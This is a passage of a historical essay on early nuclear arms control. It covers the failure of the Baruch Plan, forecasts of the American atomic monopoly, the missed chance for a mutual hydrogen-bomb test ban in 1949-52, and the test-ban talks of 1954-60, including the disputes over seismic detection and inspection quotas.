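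Much of the one-sided timing that historians often blame on Baruch was already in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States need not stop making bombs when the Authority began work, and the consultants assured American readers that their country would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway. Summerscales says that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the report but rejected Baruch's version at once. The milder text might have kept the talks going longer, but its timing was also one-sided.

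The State Department had already considered a less rigid plan in December 1945. It allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, so each side could have taken some risk at the same time. Baruch's team did not return to it. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, reports that American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages.

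On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went to the Security Council the next day, which some histories give as the date of approval. The Soviet Union could veto the proposals there, so the Commission's approval was not enough to put them into effect. The Commission kept talking, admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and suspended its work in 1949.

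### Testing the explanations

The plan failed in large part because Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke and before any government had made him an offer. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, discusses documents from Stalin's personal files that show what he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told each other during the talks.

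The Soviets were more flexible about inspection than their public position in June had suggested. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov that the country looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov suggested permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, is therefore not quite right in claiming that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech.

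But Holloway does not think these cables show that Stalin wanted a deal. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from profiting politically from its monopoly, and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative helped him do that. Two years later the Soviet position had barely changed. A November 1948 directive, summarised in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, dismissed a proposal for national quotas of atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

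About forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. If so, Stalin refused partly because of a belief about the Americans, and nothing they offered in 1946 tested that belief. Still, Stalin had started a crash programme before hearing any offer, so he was unlikely to stop it for a better one.

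American reliance on the atomic monopoly explains the failure almost as well. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that Baruch and his associates preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. American officials also had a more defensive motive, since they saw the bomb as making up for the large Soviet army that remained in Europe while the United States sent its soldiers home.

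Stimson had argued that secrecy about facts of nature would only push the Soviet Union into building a bomb in secret. But Stalin already knew about the American project from his spies, so he would have learned little about the physics from an official announcement in 1944. He might have learned something about American intentions, which was Bohr's point. The Soviet bomb effort was still small in 1944, and an approach then would have required less sacrifice than Baruch's offer did later, though it may well have failed too.

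Secrecy did clearer harm inside the United States. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and turned many officials and voters against sharing anything. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed that August, restricted the exchange of atomic information even with Britain. Groves could win arguments about Soviet progress by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the secret evidence.

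The wider Cold War is also part of the explanation. In February and March 1946, the American diplomat George Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation with Moscow, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year, Truman had lost interest in concessions. Wu also mentions the Berlin blockade and the founding of NATO, but these came after the vote, so they can explain only why the talks never recovered.

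Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. This seems right, since Stalin's programme and the American refusal to risk the monopoly would each probably have been enough alone. Better drafting by Baruch therefore probably would not have saved the plan. Writing in 1948, Oppenheimer thought Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but not the whole of it. He criticised his own government for leaving the matter to a UN forum with little diplomatic power instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly.

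### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. Some American forecasts had been close, while others were off by more than a decade.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Others could catch up within 4 years | By 1948 |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years to overcome the American lead | 1948–49 |
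| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years | About 1965 |
| Lilienthal's consultants | March 1946 | Profound change within 5 to 20 years, as a summary of general opinion | 1951–66 |
| CIA | July 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest | 1953 |

The scientists assumed that competent physicists elsewhere could repeat their work, but Groves doubted that a country ruined by war could manage such an enormous project. He also believed that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the usable uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97% of world output. He treated the uranium purchases as a state secret, so few people could check the assumption behind his forecast. The Soviet Union found enough ore in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe it occupied.

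The Soviet Union could also afford a bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe report Carl Shulman's calculation that Soviet output in 1946 was about fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Spread over four years, a programme of the same size would have taken a little under 2% of national output a year. That would have been painful for a country short of food and housing, but well within the power of a dictator who had made the bomb a priority.

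Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved one or two years. In 1946, Lilienthal's consultants had similarly guessed that disclosing American theoretical knowledge might speed up a rival by a year or so, or perhaps not at all. Stolen designs spared Soviet scientists some dead ends, but the country still had to mine the uranium and build the reactors. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years.

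Forecasts like Groves's mattered because Truman believed them. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the president's confidence in a long monopoly, early in 1946, directly to Groves. Truman could let the talks fail and try again later if the monopoly would last twenty years, but he had much less time to wait if it would last only four. An accurate forecast would not have changed Stalin's mind, but it would have made holding out for Baruch's terms look much riskier. By November 1965, when Groves's twenty years would have run out, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons.

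## Could an agreement have stopped the hydrogen bomb?

An agreement might have delayed the hydrogen bomb, but it probably would not have stopped it permanently, because Stalin wanted one too. Nobody can be sure, since the United States never offered him an agreement. American physicists had discussed the weapon since 1942, ten years before the first test. In October 1949 two of the government's scientific advisers suggested an international pledge not to build it, and in 1952 members of a State Department panel suggested a ban on testing it. If such advice counts as a proposal, the proposal lag for the hydrogen bomb was minus three years, but the agreement lag was still almost eleven years.

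### An old idea becomes urgent

The physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller talked about a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) explains why the idea made little progress during the war. Physicists hoped to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but by 1944 they feared that it would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form, would make ignition easier, but tritium was extremely difficult to produce.

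The hydrogen bomb was still under discussion in May 1945, when Oppenheimer told officials that it would take at least three years to develop and might yield 10 to 100 megatons. That month, James Conant urged the government to give equal priority to research on the weapon and to an international armament commission. He thought there were five to ten years to do both. The first test came seven and a half years later.

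The Soviet atomic test of 29 August 1949 made the question urgent. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he proposed an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". Teller and two other prominent physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, were soon lobbying for it in Washington, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

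Strauss asked the AEC to consult its General Advisory Committee. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of nine scientists and engineers, and the AEC almost always took its technical advice.

### What the advisers recommended

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and expected it to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing fission bombs (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also warned that theory could not settle whether a design would work. Somebody would have to build the bomb and explode it, perhaps many times. This made testing an obvious stage at which to stop the weapon, since no government could count on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested.

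None of the eight supported an all-out programme, though they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked the AEC to study how to produce more fissile material, urged more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and backed research on fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to commit to not building the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They feared the weapon might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped American restraint would set an example. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

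Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States could very probably detect preparations that had advanced as far as a test, and that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if another country broke its word. Fermi testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

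Fermi and Rabi had the better proposal. The majority's proposal depended on the Soviet Union following an American example, and Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, could not see why it would. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed with Acheson in *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb*, his 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. He found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope. The mutual pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed depended less on Soviet goodwill, because the United States could go ahead if the Soviet Union refused. But as a reviewer of Bundy's later book noted in The New York Review of Books, the idea was ignored both by the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb and by the people who wanted one as soon as possible.

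Oppenheimer later found the majority's position awkward to defend. In hearing testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he maintained that the committee's opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. When the government's lawyer read him the line about never producing the weapon, he conceded that the committee had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

Most of these scientists had changed their minds at least once. Galison and Bernstein describe Fermi and Oppenheimer supporting the weapon during the war, opposing it on moral grounds in late 1945, supporting work on it again from 1947, and turning against it in autumn 1949. Of the main participants, only Teller was consistent. The scientists were therefore not divided into two fixed camps, and there was room for compromise between them.

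### Four months, mostly in secret

Sixteen people had a formal part in the decision: the eight advisers, the five AEC commissioners, the Secretaries of State and Defense, and Truman. Probably several dozen took part, counting the lobbyists, the military chiefs and the staff who wrote papers for them.

The commissioners split three to two against the Super, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. Truman received their conflicting advice on 9 November and soon asked Lilienthal, Acheson and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him together. The three met only twice. Lilienthal and Johnson quarrelled so badly at the first meeting that Acheson put off the second until he had worked out a recommendation by talking to each separately.

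Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, 130 days after he had announced the Soviet atomic test. That was not an absurdly short time for such a decision. Secrecy did more harm than the short timeline, because it excluded people who might have improved the decision and left others badly informed. George Kennan, the State Department's senior policy planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could hardly judge whether it needed a more powerful one.

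The public knew almost nothing about the hydrogen bomb. A senator let the secret slip on television on 1 November, but no newspaper followed it up for nearly three weeks. Detailed articles appeared only in mid-January, which gave readers about a fortnight to form an opinion before Truman decided. The General Advisory Committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but Truman wanted to decide before a debate could begin. Senator McMahon had also hinted at trouble in Congress if he did not get the programme he wanted.

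By 19 January Truman had found the argument he needed in a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. They wrote that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable and that American restraint would not prevent one. Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice.

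Bundy thinks Truman chose rightly between the two options he was given, building the weapon or holding back alone. Nobody presented Truman with the third option of asking the Soviet Union for a mutual ban. Bundy found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their idea, and no evidence that Acheson ever studied it.

The failure of the Baruch Plan helps explain this. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had worked on the American proposal of 1946 and watched the Soviet Union reject it. Since then, American policy had required thorough international control before any disarmament. In autumn 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that anything less strict would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Officials had become so committed to a comprehensive scheme that they saw a modest one as weakness. Yet a ban on large tests would have avoided two of the main Soviet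 objections to the Baruch Plan, because it needed neither an international authority nor foreigners on Soviet soil.

### The 1952 proposal

Truman had approved a weapon that nobody knew how to make. In March 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the idea that made it workable. Oppenheimer told his 1954 hearing that the new design was so "technically sweet" that no one could argue against it. The AEC planned the first full test for 1 November 1952 at Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific.

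In April 1952 Acheson set up a panel of five consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer became chairman, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. Bundy, then a young professor at Harvard, became the panel's executive secretary, so he was not neutral when he wrote about the question as a historian thirty years later.

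The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record Bush's suggestion on 6 May that the United States agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Americans would then learn, without having to inspect Soviet territory, whether the Soviet government kept its word. Bush called this an illustration, not a firm proposal. John Ferguson, of the department's policy planning staff, doubted its usefulness because the United States had been telling the world that disclosure and verification had to come first, and an agreement without inspectors would suggest that these were unnecessary. Those at the meeting still agreed that officials should consider the idea carefully.

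The main attraction of a test ban was that tests would be hard to hide. Winds carry the radioactive debris of a multi-megaton explosion across borders, where aircraft can collect it. American aircraft had already detected a much smaller Soviet explosion this way in 1949. Nobody in 1952 had fully contained even a small nuclear explosion underground, so a government could hardly have hidden a huge one there.

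The ban would still have needed a careful definition of what it prohibited. Two weeks after its first hydrogen bomb test, the United States exploded a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons. The Soviet bomb of August 1953, which contained fusion fuel, yielded about 400. A limit based only on yield could have prohibited the American fission bomb and allowed the Soviet one. Chemists would have had to work out from the debris what had exploded, and the two governments might well have argued over the results. No one abroad could have detected design work or the production of fusion fuel.

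The panel finished a paper on the timing of the test in early September. Its members argued that an American success would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and press them to match it. They also doubted that the United States would gain if both sides had hydrogen bombs, because the United States and its European allies had more large cities to lose. Hydrogen bombs would also let the Soviet Union get more destruction out of its smaller supply of fissile material. The panel thought the large American lead in atomic bombs made it safe to wait.

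An agreement would not have delayed a weapon that was ready for use, because the hydrogen device weighed about 80 tons and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test before they could start stockpiling bombs.

### Why officials turned it down

Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, gave Acheson the main case against the panel. He expected the Soviet Union to catch up in its laboratories during a ban and then break the ban by testing. He also doubted that the United States could always detect violations from outside, and was sure that the Soviet government would never accept inspectors if they became necessary. He thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement.

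Nitze's worry about cheating was reasonable, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to a later plan on much the same grounds in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954). But the danger was smaller than it sounds. American laboratories could have continued theoretical work during a ban, and the United States could have begun testing as soon as it detected another country's explosion. If the General Advisory Committee was right that a workable design might take many tests, a country that broke the ban would not have had a reliable weapon after its first one. Those who hoped to frighten Moscow were disappointed, because the Soviet Union tested a bomb containing fusion fuel nine months after the American explosion.

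Politics was probably a bigger obstacle than any of these arguments. American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and a presidential election was due on 4 November. Several officials who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had left the government, and others had changed their minds. Bush took his case to Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme that had so much technical success and political support. Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new Secretary of Defense, dismissed the panel's ideas at a National Security Council meeting in October. Lovett also suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal, but he would almost certainly have rejected it.

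Even a two-week delay proved too difficult. Bush had argued that it was improper to carry out such a test days before an election, when the next president would have to live with the result. Truman let it be known that he would not mind a postponement if somebody found a technical reason, but he refused to order one. An AEC commissioner flew to Enewetak to look for a reason but found that the weather favoured going ahead. The test took place on schedule and destroyed the island on which the device stood.

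The government then argued about whether to tell the public. In the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952), a memorandum dated 12 November, Lovett opposed any announcement, while the Acting Secretary of State accepted a draft from the AEC. Four days later the AEC said only that its recent tests had included experiments contributing to thermonuclear research.

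### Would Stalin have held back?

An agreement could have stopped the hydrogen bomb only if Soviet leaders had been willing to accept one. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who did most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and who later became a famous dissident, did not believe they were. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and his circle already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in either case. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, also doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint.

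The dates mostly support those who doubt that an agreement could have stopped the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov joined a Soviet group studying the weapon in 1948, well before Truman's decision to develop it. The Soviet government ordered full development in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which may have sped up the work. But the research was already under way, and Soviet leaders had just acquired an atomic bomb despite every suggestion that they do without one.

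Sakharov's argument is strongest against the majority of the General Advisory Committee, who wanted the United States to stop on its own. It is somewhat weaker against a mutual test ban. In 1952 the United States was months from testing a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union was not, so a ban would have held back the country that was ahead. Stalin could have seen an advantage in signing even if he trusted nobody. He might also have signed and carried on with the research, as Nitze feared, in which case the ban would have postponed the weapon without preventing it.

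Timing might also have mattered. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test. If Truman had postponed the test by six months, Eisenhower could have put the question to new Soviet leaders before either country had a hydrogen bomb. There is no strong reason to think they would have agreed, since they went ahead with their own test that August. Still, Sakharov's account of Stalin's attitude is not enough to establish how they would have responded.

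Bundy claims less than the title of his essay suggests. He writes that "a great opportunity for workable arms control may have been missed", but does not say that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that a ban would have lasted. He mainly objects that nobody tried. Barton Bernstein was similarly careful, and phrased the subtitle of his detailed study of the 1952 panel as a question, "A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?"

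### What waiting would have cost

Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. If the United States had started only after a successful Soviet test, he said, it might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined this claim in *The Advisors*, his book on the debate. He compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States would have had plenty of time even if it had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test.

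The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 got most of its energy from fission and could not be scaled up to many megatons. The Soviets first tested a design comparable with the American one in November 1955. The United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb 33 months after Truman's decision to develop one, and only 20 months after Teller and Ulam's idea.

| American programme | Time to first test | First American test | Compared with the Soviet test of November 1955 |
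|---|---|---|---|
| Starts January 1950, as it did | 33 months | November 1952 | 3 years earlier |
| Starts August 1953, with no earlier research | 33 months | May 1956 | 6 months later |
| Starts August 1953, with the design idea already in hand | 20 months | April 1955 | 7 months earlier |

The last row is closest to what would have happened if the Soviet Union had broken a test ban, because the ban would still have allowed theoretical work. Teller and Ulam had their idea before anyone had tested a thermonuclear device, so American scientists could have found it while obeying the ban.

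These dates make York's case look slightly stronger than it is. The Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft, whereas the first American device was far too heavy for one to carry. Adding the 18 months expected for making a usable weapon moves the middle row to about November 1957, two years after the Soviet test. But the Soviet Union would have needed time to build a stockpile. In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 warheads to the Soviet Union's estimated 200. Some of the American warheads were hydrogen bombs by then, but an all-fission arsenal could still have destroyed the Soviet Union's cities. It is hard to see how Stalin's successors could have safely used a temporary lead.

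York worked this out with hindsight. Officials in 1952 did not know how far Soviet scientists had got, but they did know about the American fission stockpile, which the General Advisory Committee had cited in 1949 as a reason for restraint.

York's argument matters even if Moscow would certainly have refused. A prompt refusal would have delayed the American test by perhaps a few months. If the Soviet Union had agreed and then cheated, the United States would probably have been behind on the hydrogen bomb for a short period, while still holding a much larger atomic arsenal. Given those risks, an offer with even a small chance of success was worth making. It needed to come before the first test in November 1952, because a ban on first tests could not keep the weapon out of the world once one country had tested it.

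Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it ignored politics. An American president who had unilaterally decided not to build the weapon, and then had to announce that the Soviet Union had one, would have suffered terrible political damage. This is a good reason to reject the promise Oppenheimer and Conant wanted. It is a weaker reason not to propose a mutual ban, because if Stalin had refused, the president could have gone ahead with the test and told the public why.

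## Why did a ban on nuclear tests take until 1963?

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, made the first public call for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, almost nine years after Hiroshima. The treaty followed nine years and four months later. For most of that time the nuclear powers wanted, or claimed to want, a ban on every kind of test. They argued for years about how to detect underground explosions, then left underground tests out of the treaty and finished negotiating it in ten days. But the United States first offered a ban without underground tests in 1959, so the dispute over detection explains only part of the delay.

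### Castle Bravo

Nehru was reacting to Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The planners had expected 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the forecast as 8 megatons. The exact reasons for the error are still secret, but physicists usually say that the designers treated lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, as inert, when in fact it added to the explosion.

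The device stood on a coral reef. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* estimates that the blast vaporised about ten million tons of sand, coral and water. Much of this fell as radioactive ash on inhabited islands. American forces evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own servicemen, but took two days to reach the people of Utirik and Rongelap, which was 110 miles from the explosion. In April the islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. American officials called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but continued testing in the interests of "general peace and security".

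The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and its crew of 23, who were 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had drawn that area to keep foreign observers away rather than to protect health. The test became world news when the sick crew reached port on 14 March. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The earlier arguments over the hydrogen bomb had been secret, but now newspaper readers could learn what the weapon did to people far away from it.

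### Nehru's proposal and the Soviet offer

On 2 April Nehru proposed a "standstill agreement", under which countries would stop testing while they negotiated disarmament. The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared Soviet cheating, but Eisenhower was more tempted. He told the National Security Council in May that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians on the spot. But Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, and senior Pentagon officials wanted more tests to keep the United States ahead, and Eisenhower did not overrule them.

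On 10 May 1955, the Soviet Union proposed ending nuclear tests as part of a package that would also have cut conventional forces and eliminated nuclear weapons. Much of the package resembled an earlier British and French plan, but the United States backed away from those ideas. It refused to stop testing without wider controls, including limits on the production of bomb material and some protection against surprise attack.

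By 1957 the Soviet Union was willing to separate a test ban from the rest of disarmament, and in June it proposed a pause in testing of two or three years. In August the United States agreed to a two-year pause, but only if both countries also stopped producing material for weapons. The Soviet Union refused. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States and Britain did not formally drop the link between a test ban and general disarmament until March 1959.

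Linking the two had some logic, since the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, but it probably harmed American interests. In March 1958 a White House panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that by the end of that year the United States would lead the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. A ban would have preserved that lead. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) recall Bethe's warning that further testing could only shrink the lead. By the end of 1961 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in very large bombs.

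Britain went slowly because its government wanted to test a hydrogen bomb before any ban and to get nuclear information from the Americans, whose 1946 law forbade sharing it. In 1957 Britain urged the United States to tie a pause in testing closely to the halt in production, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. Britain did not seriously join the search for a ban until 1958, when it was completing its hydrogen bomb tests and Congress changed the law.

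### Fallout and public opinion

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests, by Burr and Montford's count. People worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that behaves chemically like calcium. It falls on grass, passes through cows into milk, and settles in growing bones. *From Activism to Apathy*, an article by the historian Paul Boyer, describes a fallout scare across the United States, with radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. The AEC denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its internal studies were less reassuring. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

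Scientists led much of the protest. The American chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 in the Soviet Union, and presented his petition to the United Nations in January 1958. Later that year scientists and volunteers in St Louis began the Baby Tooth Survey, which asked families to send in children's milk teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in them. The first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 was building up.

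American support for a test ban in the late 1950s depended heavily on how the question was worded. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* reprints the wording of several polls. In April 1957, Gallup asked whether the United States should agree to stop testing if all other nations, including Russia, did so, and 64% said yes. In April 1958, it asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28% said yes, although the Soviet Union had just announced a halt of its own. Most Americans wanted a ban that applied to everyone, but far fewer wanted the United States to stop without one. Histories often report that support rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. The second figure is about right, but if the 1954 question did not mention other countries, some of the rise came from the wording.

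Public pressure helped bring the governments to the table, but it could not solve the problem of detecting cheating underground. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) compared more than 500 surveys with government decisions and concluded that support of 60 to 69% can sway arms control policy even against powerful officials. Support for a mutual ban had reached that level by 1957, six years before the treaty. In April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that refining weapons further was not worth the "moral isolation" of the United States.

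### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Radioactive debris, sound waves and a burst of radio energy reveal a nuclear explosion in the open air. If the explosion is buried deeply enough, distant instruments record only a tremor. The United States carried out the first fully contained underground test, called Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, and from then on anyone designing a test ban had to deal with explosions that might be mistaken for earthquakes.

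In principle, seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every recording station should be a push. Most earthquakes happen when blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. A clear pull therefore rules out a bomb. But with a small or distant event, the first movement disappears into the ground's constant background shaking, and the rest of the record may not show which it was. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times more common with each step down the magnitude scale, so trying to detect smaller explosions produces a much longer list of suspicious events.

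The Soviet Union stopped testing on 31 March 1958, just after it had finished a series, and challenged the other nuclear powers to follow. Eisenhower called this a gimmick but proposed that scientists from both sides study how to monitor a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. The Americans first wanted 650 monitoring posts and the Soviets 100 to 110, and the British brokered a compromise of about 170. The experts concluded that this network could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

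This encouraged Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt to testing the day after the experts finished. But that autumn the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, and their signals seemed to show the experts had been too optimistic. American officials now thought the Geneva network could reliably detect underground tests only down to about 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. In January 1959 they told this to the Soviet delegates, who had expected to build a treaty on the experts' report. The Soviets called the new data a diversion, and Dulles admitted privately that the change would look like a breach of faith.

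The new analysis was seriously flawed because the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists also had doubts. But the work was so secret, Burr and Montford explain, that several years passed before a new review found the error. By then the overestimate had shaped the American position on inspections.

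Other objections to a ban were sounder. In 1959 scientists at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, and the Livermore weapons laboratory studied Edward Teller's suggestion that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the explosion. In theory, a 300-kiloton bomb could produce the tremor of a one-kiloton bomb. Bethe, who supported a ban, checked the theory and largely agreed with it. The Soviets accepted the physics but doubted that anyone would do it. They had some reason for doubt, since the cavity would have had to be hundreds of metres across. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, thought his agency could spot so much digging fairly easily.

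### How many inspections?

Seismographs could not settle every case, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. The Soviet Union at first demanded that the commission running the system act only by unanimous vote, which would have let it block any inspection on its own soil. In early 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested that each country accept a fixed number of inspections a year without a vote. Khrushchev took up the idea in May but said that "no large number would be necessary".

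The talks gradually turned into a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. In June 1959 American officials were discussing 100. By 1960 they had settled on about 20, and the two sides moved closer after that but never agreed on a number.

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to early 1961 | About 20 a year | 3 a year |
| May 1961 | 15, offered secretly | 3 |
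| Late 1961 | | None |
| December 1962 to early 1963 | 8 to 10, with Kennedy willing to consider 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Treaty of August 1963 | None | None |

The American figure of 20 came from a rule of thumb that officials should visit 20% of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies that they expected about 100 a year. If the true number was half that, the same rule would have required only ten visits, close to what Kennedy's officials later treated as enough. The mistaken count therefore probably made an agreement harder to reach.

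The number of inspections mattered for catching cheats. If inspectors chose at random among 100 suspicious tremors and always recognised a nuclear test when they visited, 20 visits would give them a 20% chance of catching a country that tested secretly once, and about an 89% chance of catching one that tested ten times. With three visits, those chances would fall to 3% and about 26%. Good intelligence about where to look would have improved the odds, but an American panel warned that even inspectors at the site might struggle to prove that a test had taken place.

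Whether such odds were good enough depended on what people expected from inspection. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State, would have accepted an "imperfect" system so long as it made cheating risky. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that could not fail. Herter had the better argument, because a country usually needs several tests to develop a new weapon, and even a moderate chance of exposure each time might have deterred it. But a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so the conservatives' objections still mattered.

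Both governments also cared about inspection for reasons beyond telling tests from earthquakes. Eisenhower hoped it would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev regarded it as spying, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". Better seismographs would have reduced the need for visits but not removed this conflict.

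### The moratorium and its collapse

Talks on a test ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all voluntarily paused testing while they negotiated. All three had hurried to finish tests beforehand. The pause lasted 34 months, although it had no inspectors or penalties and Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by it. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

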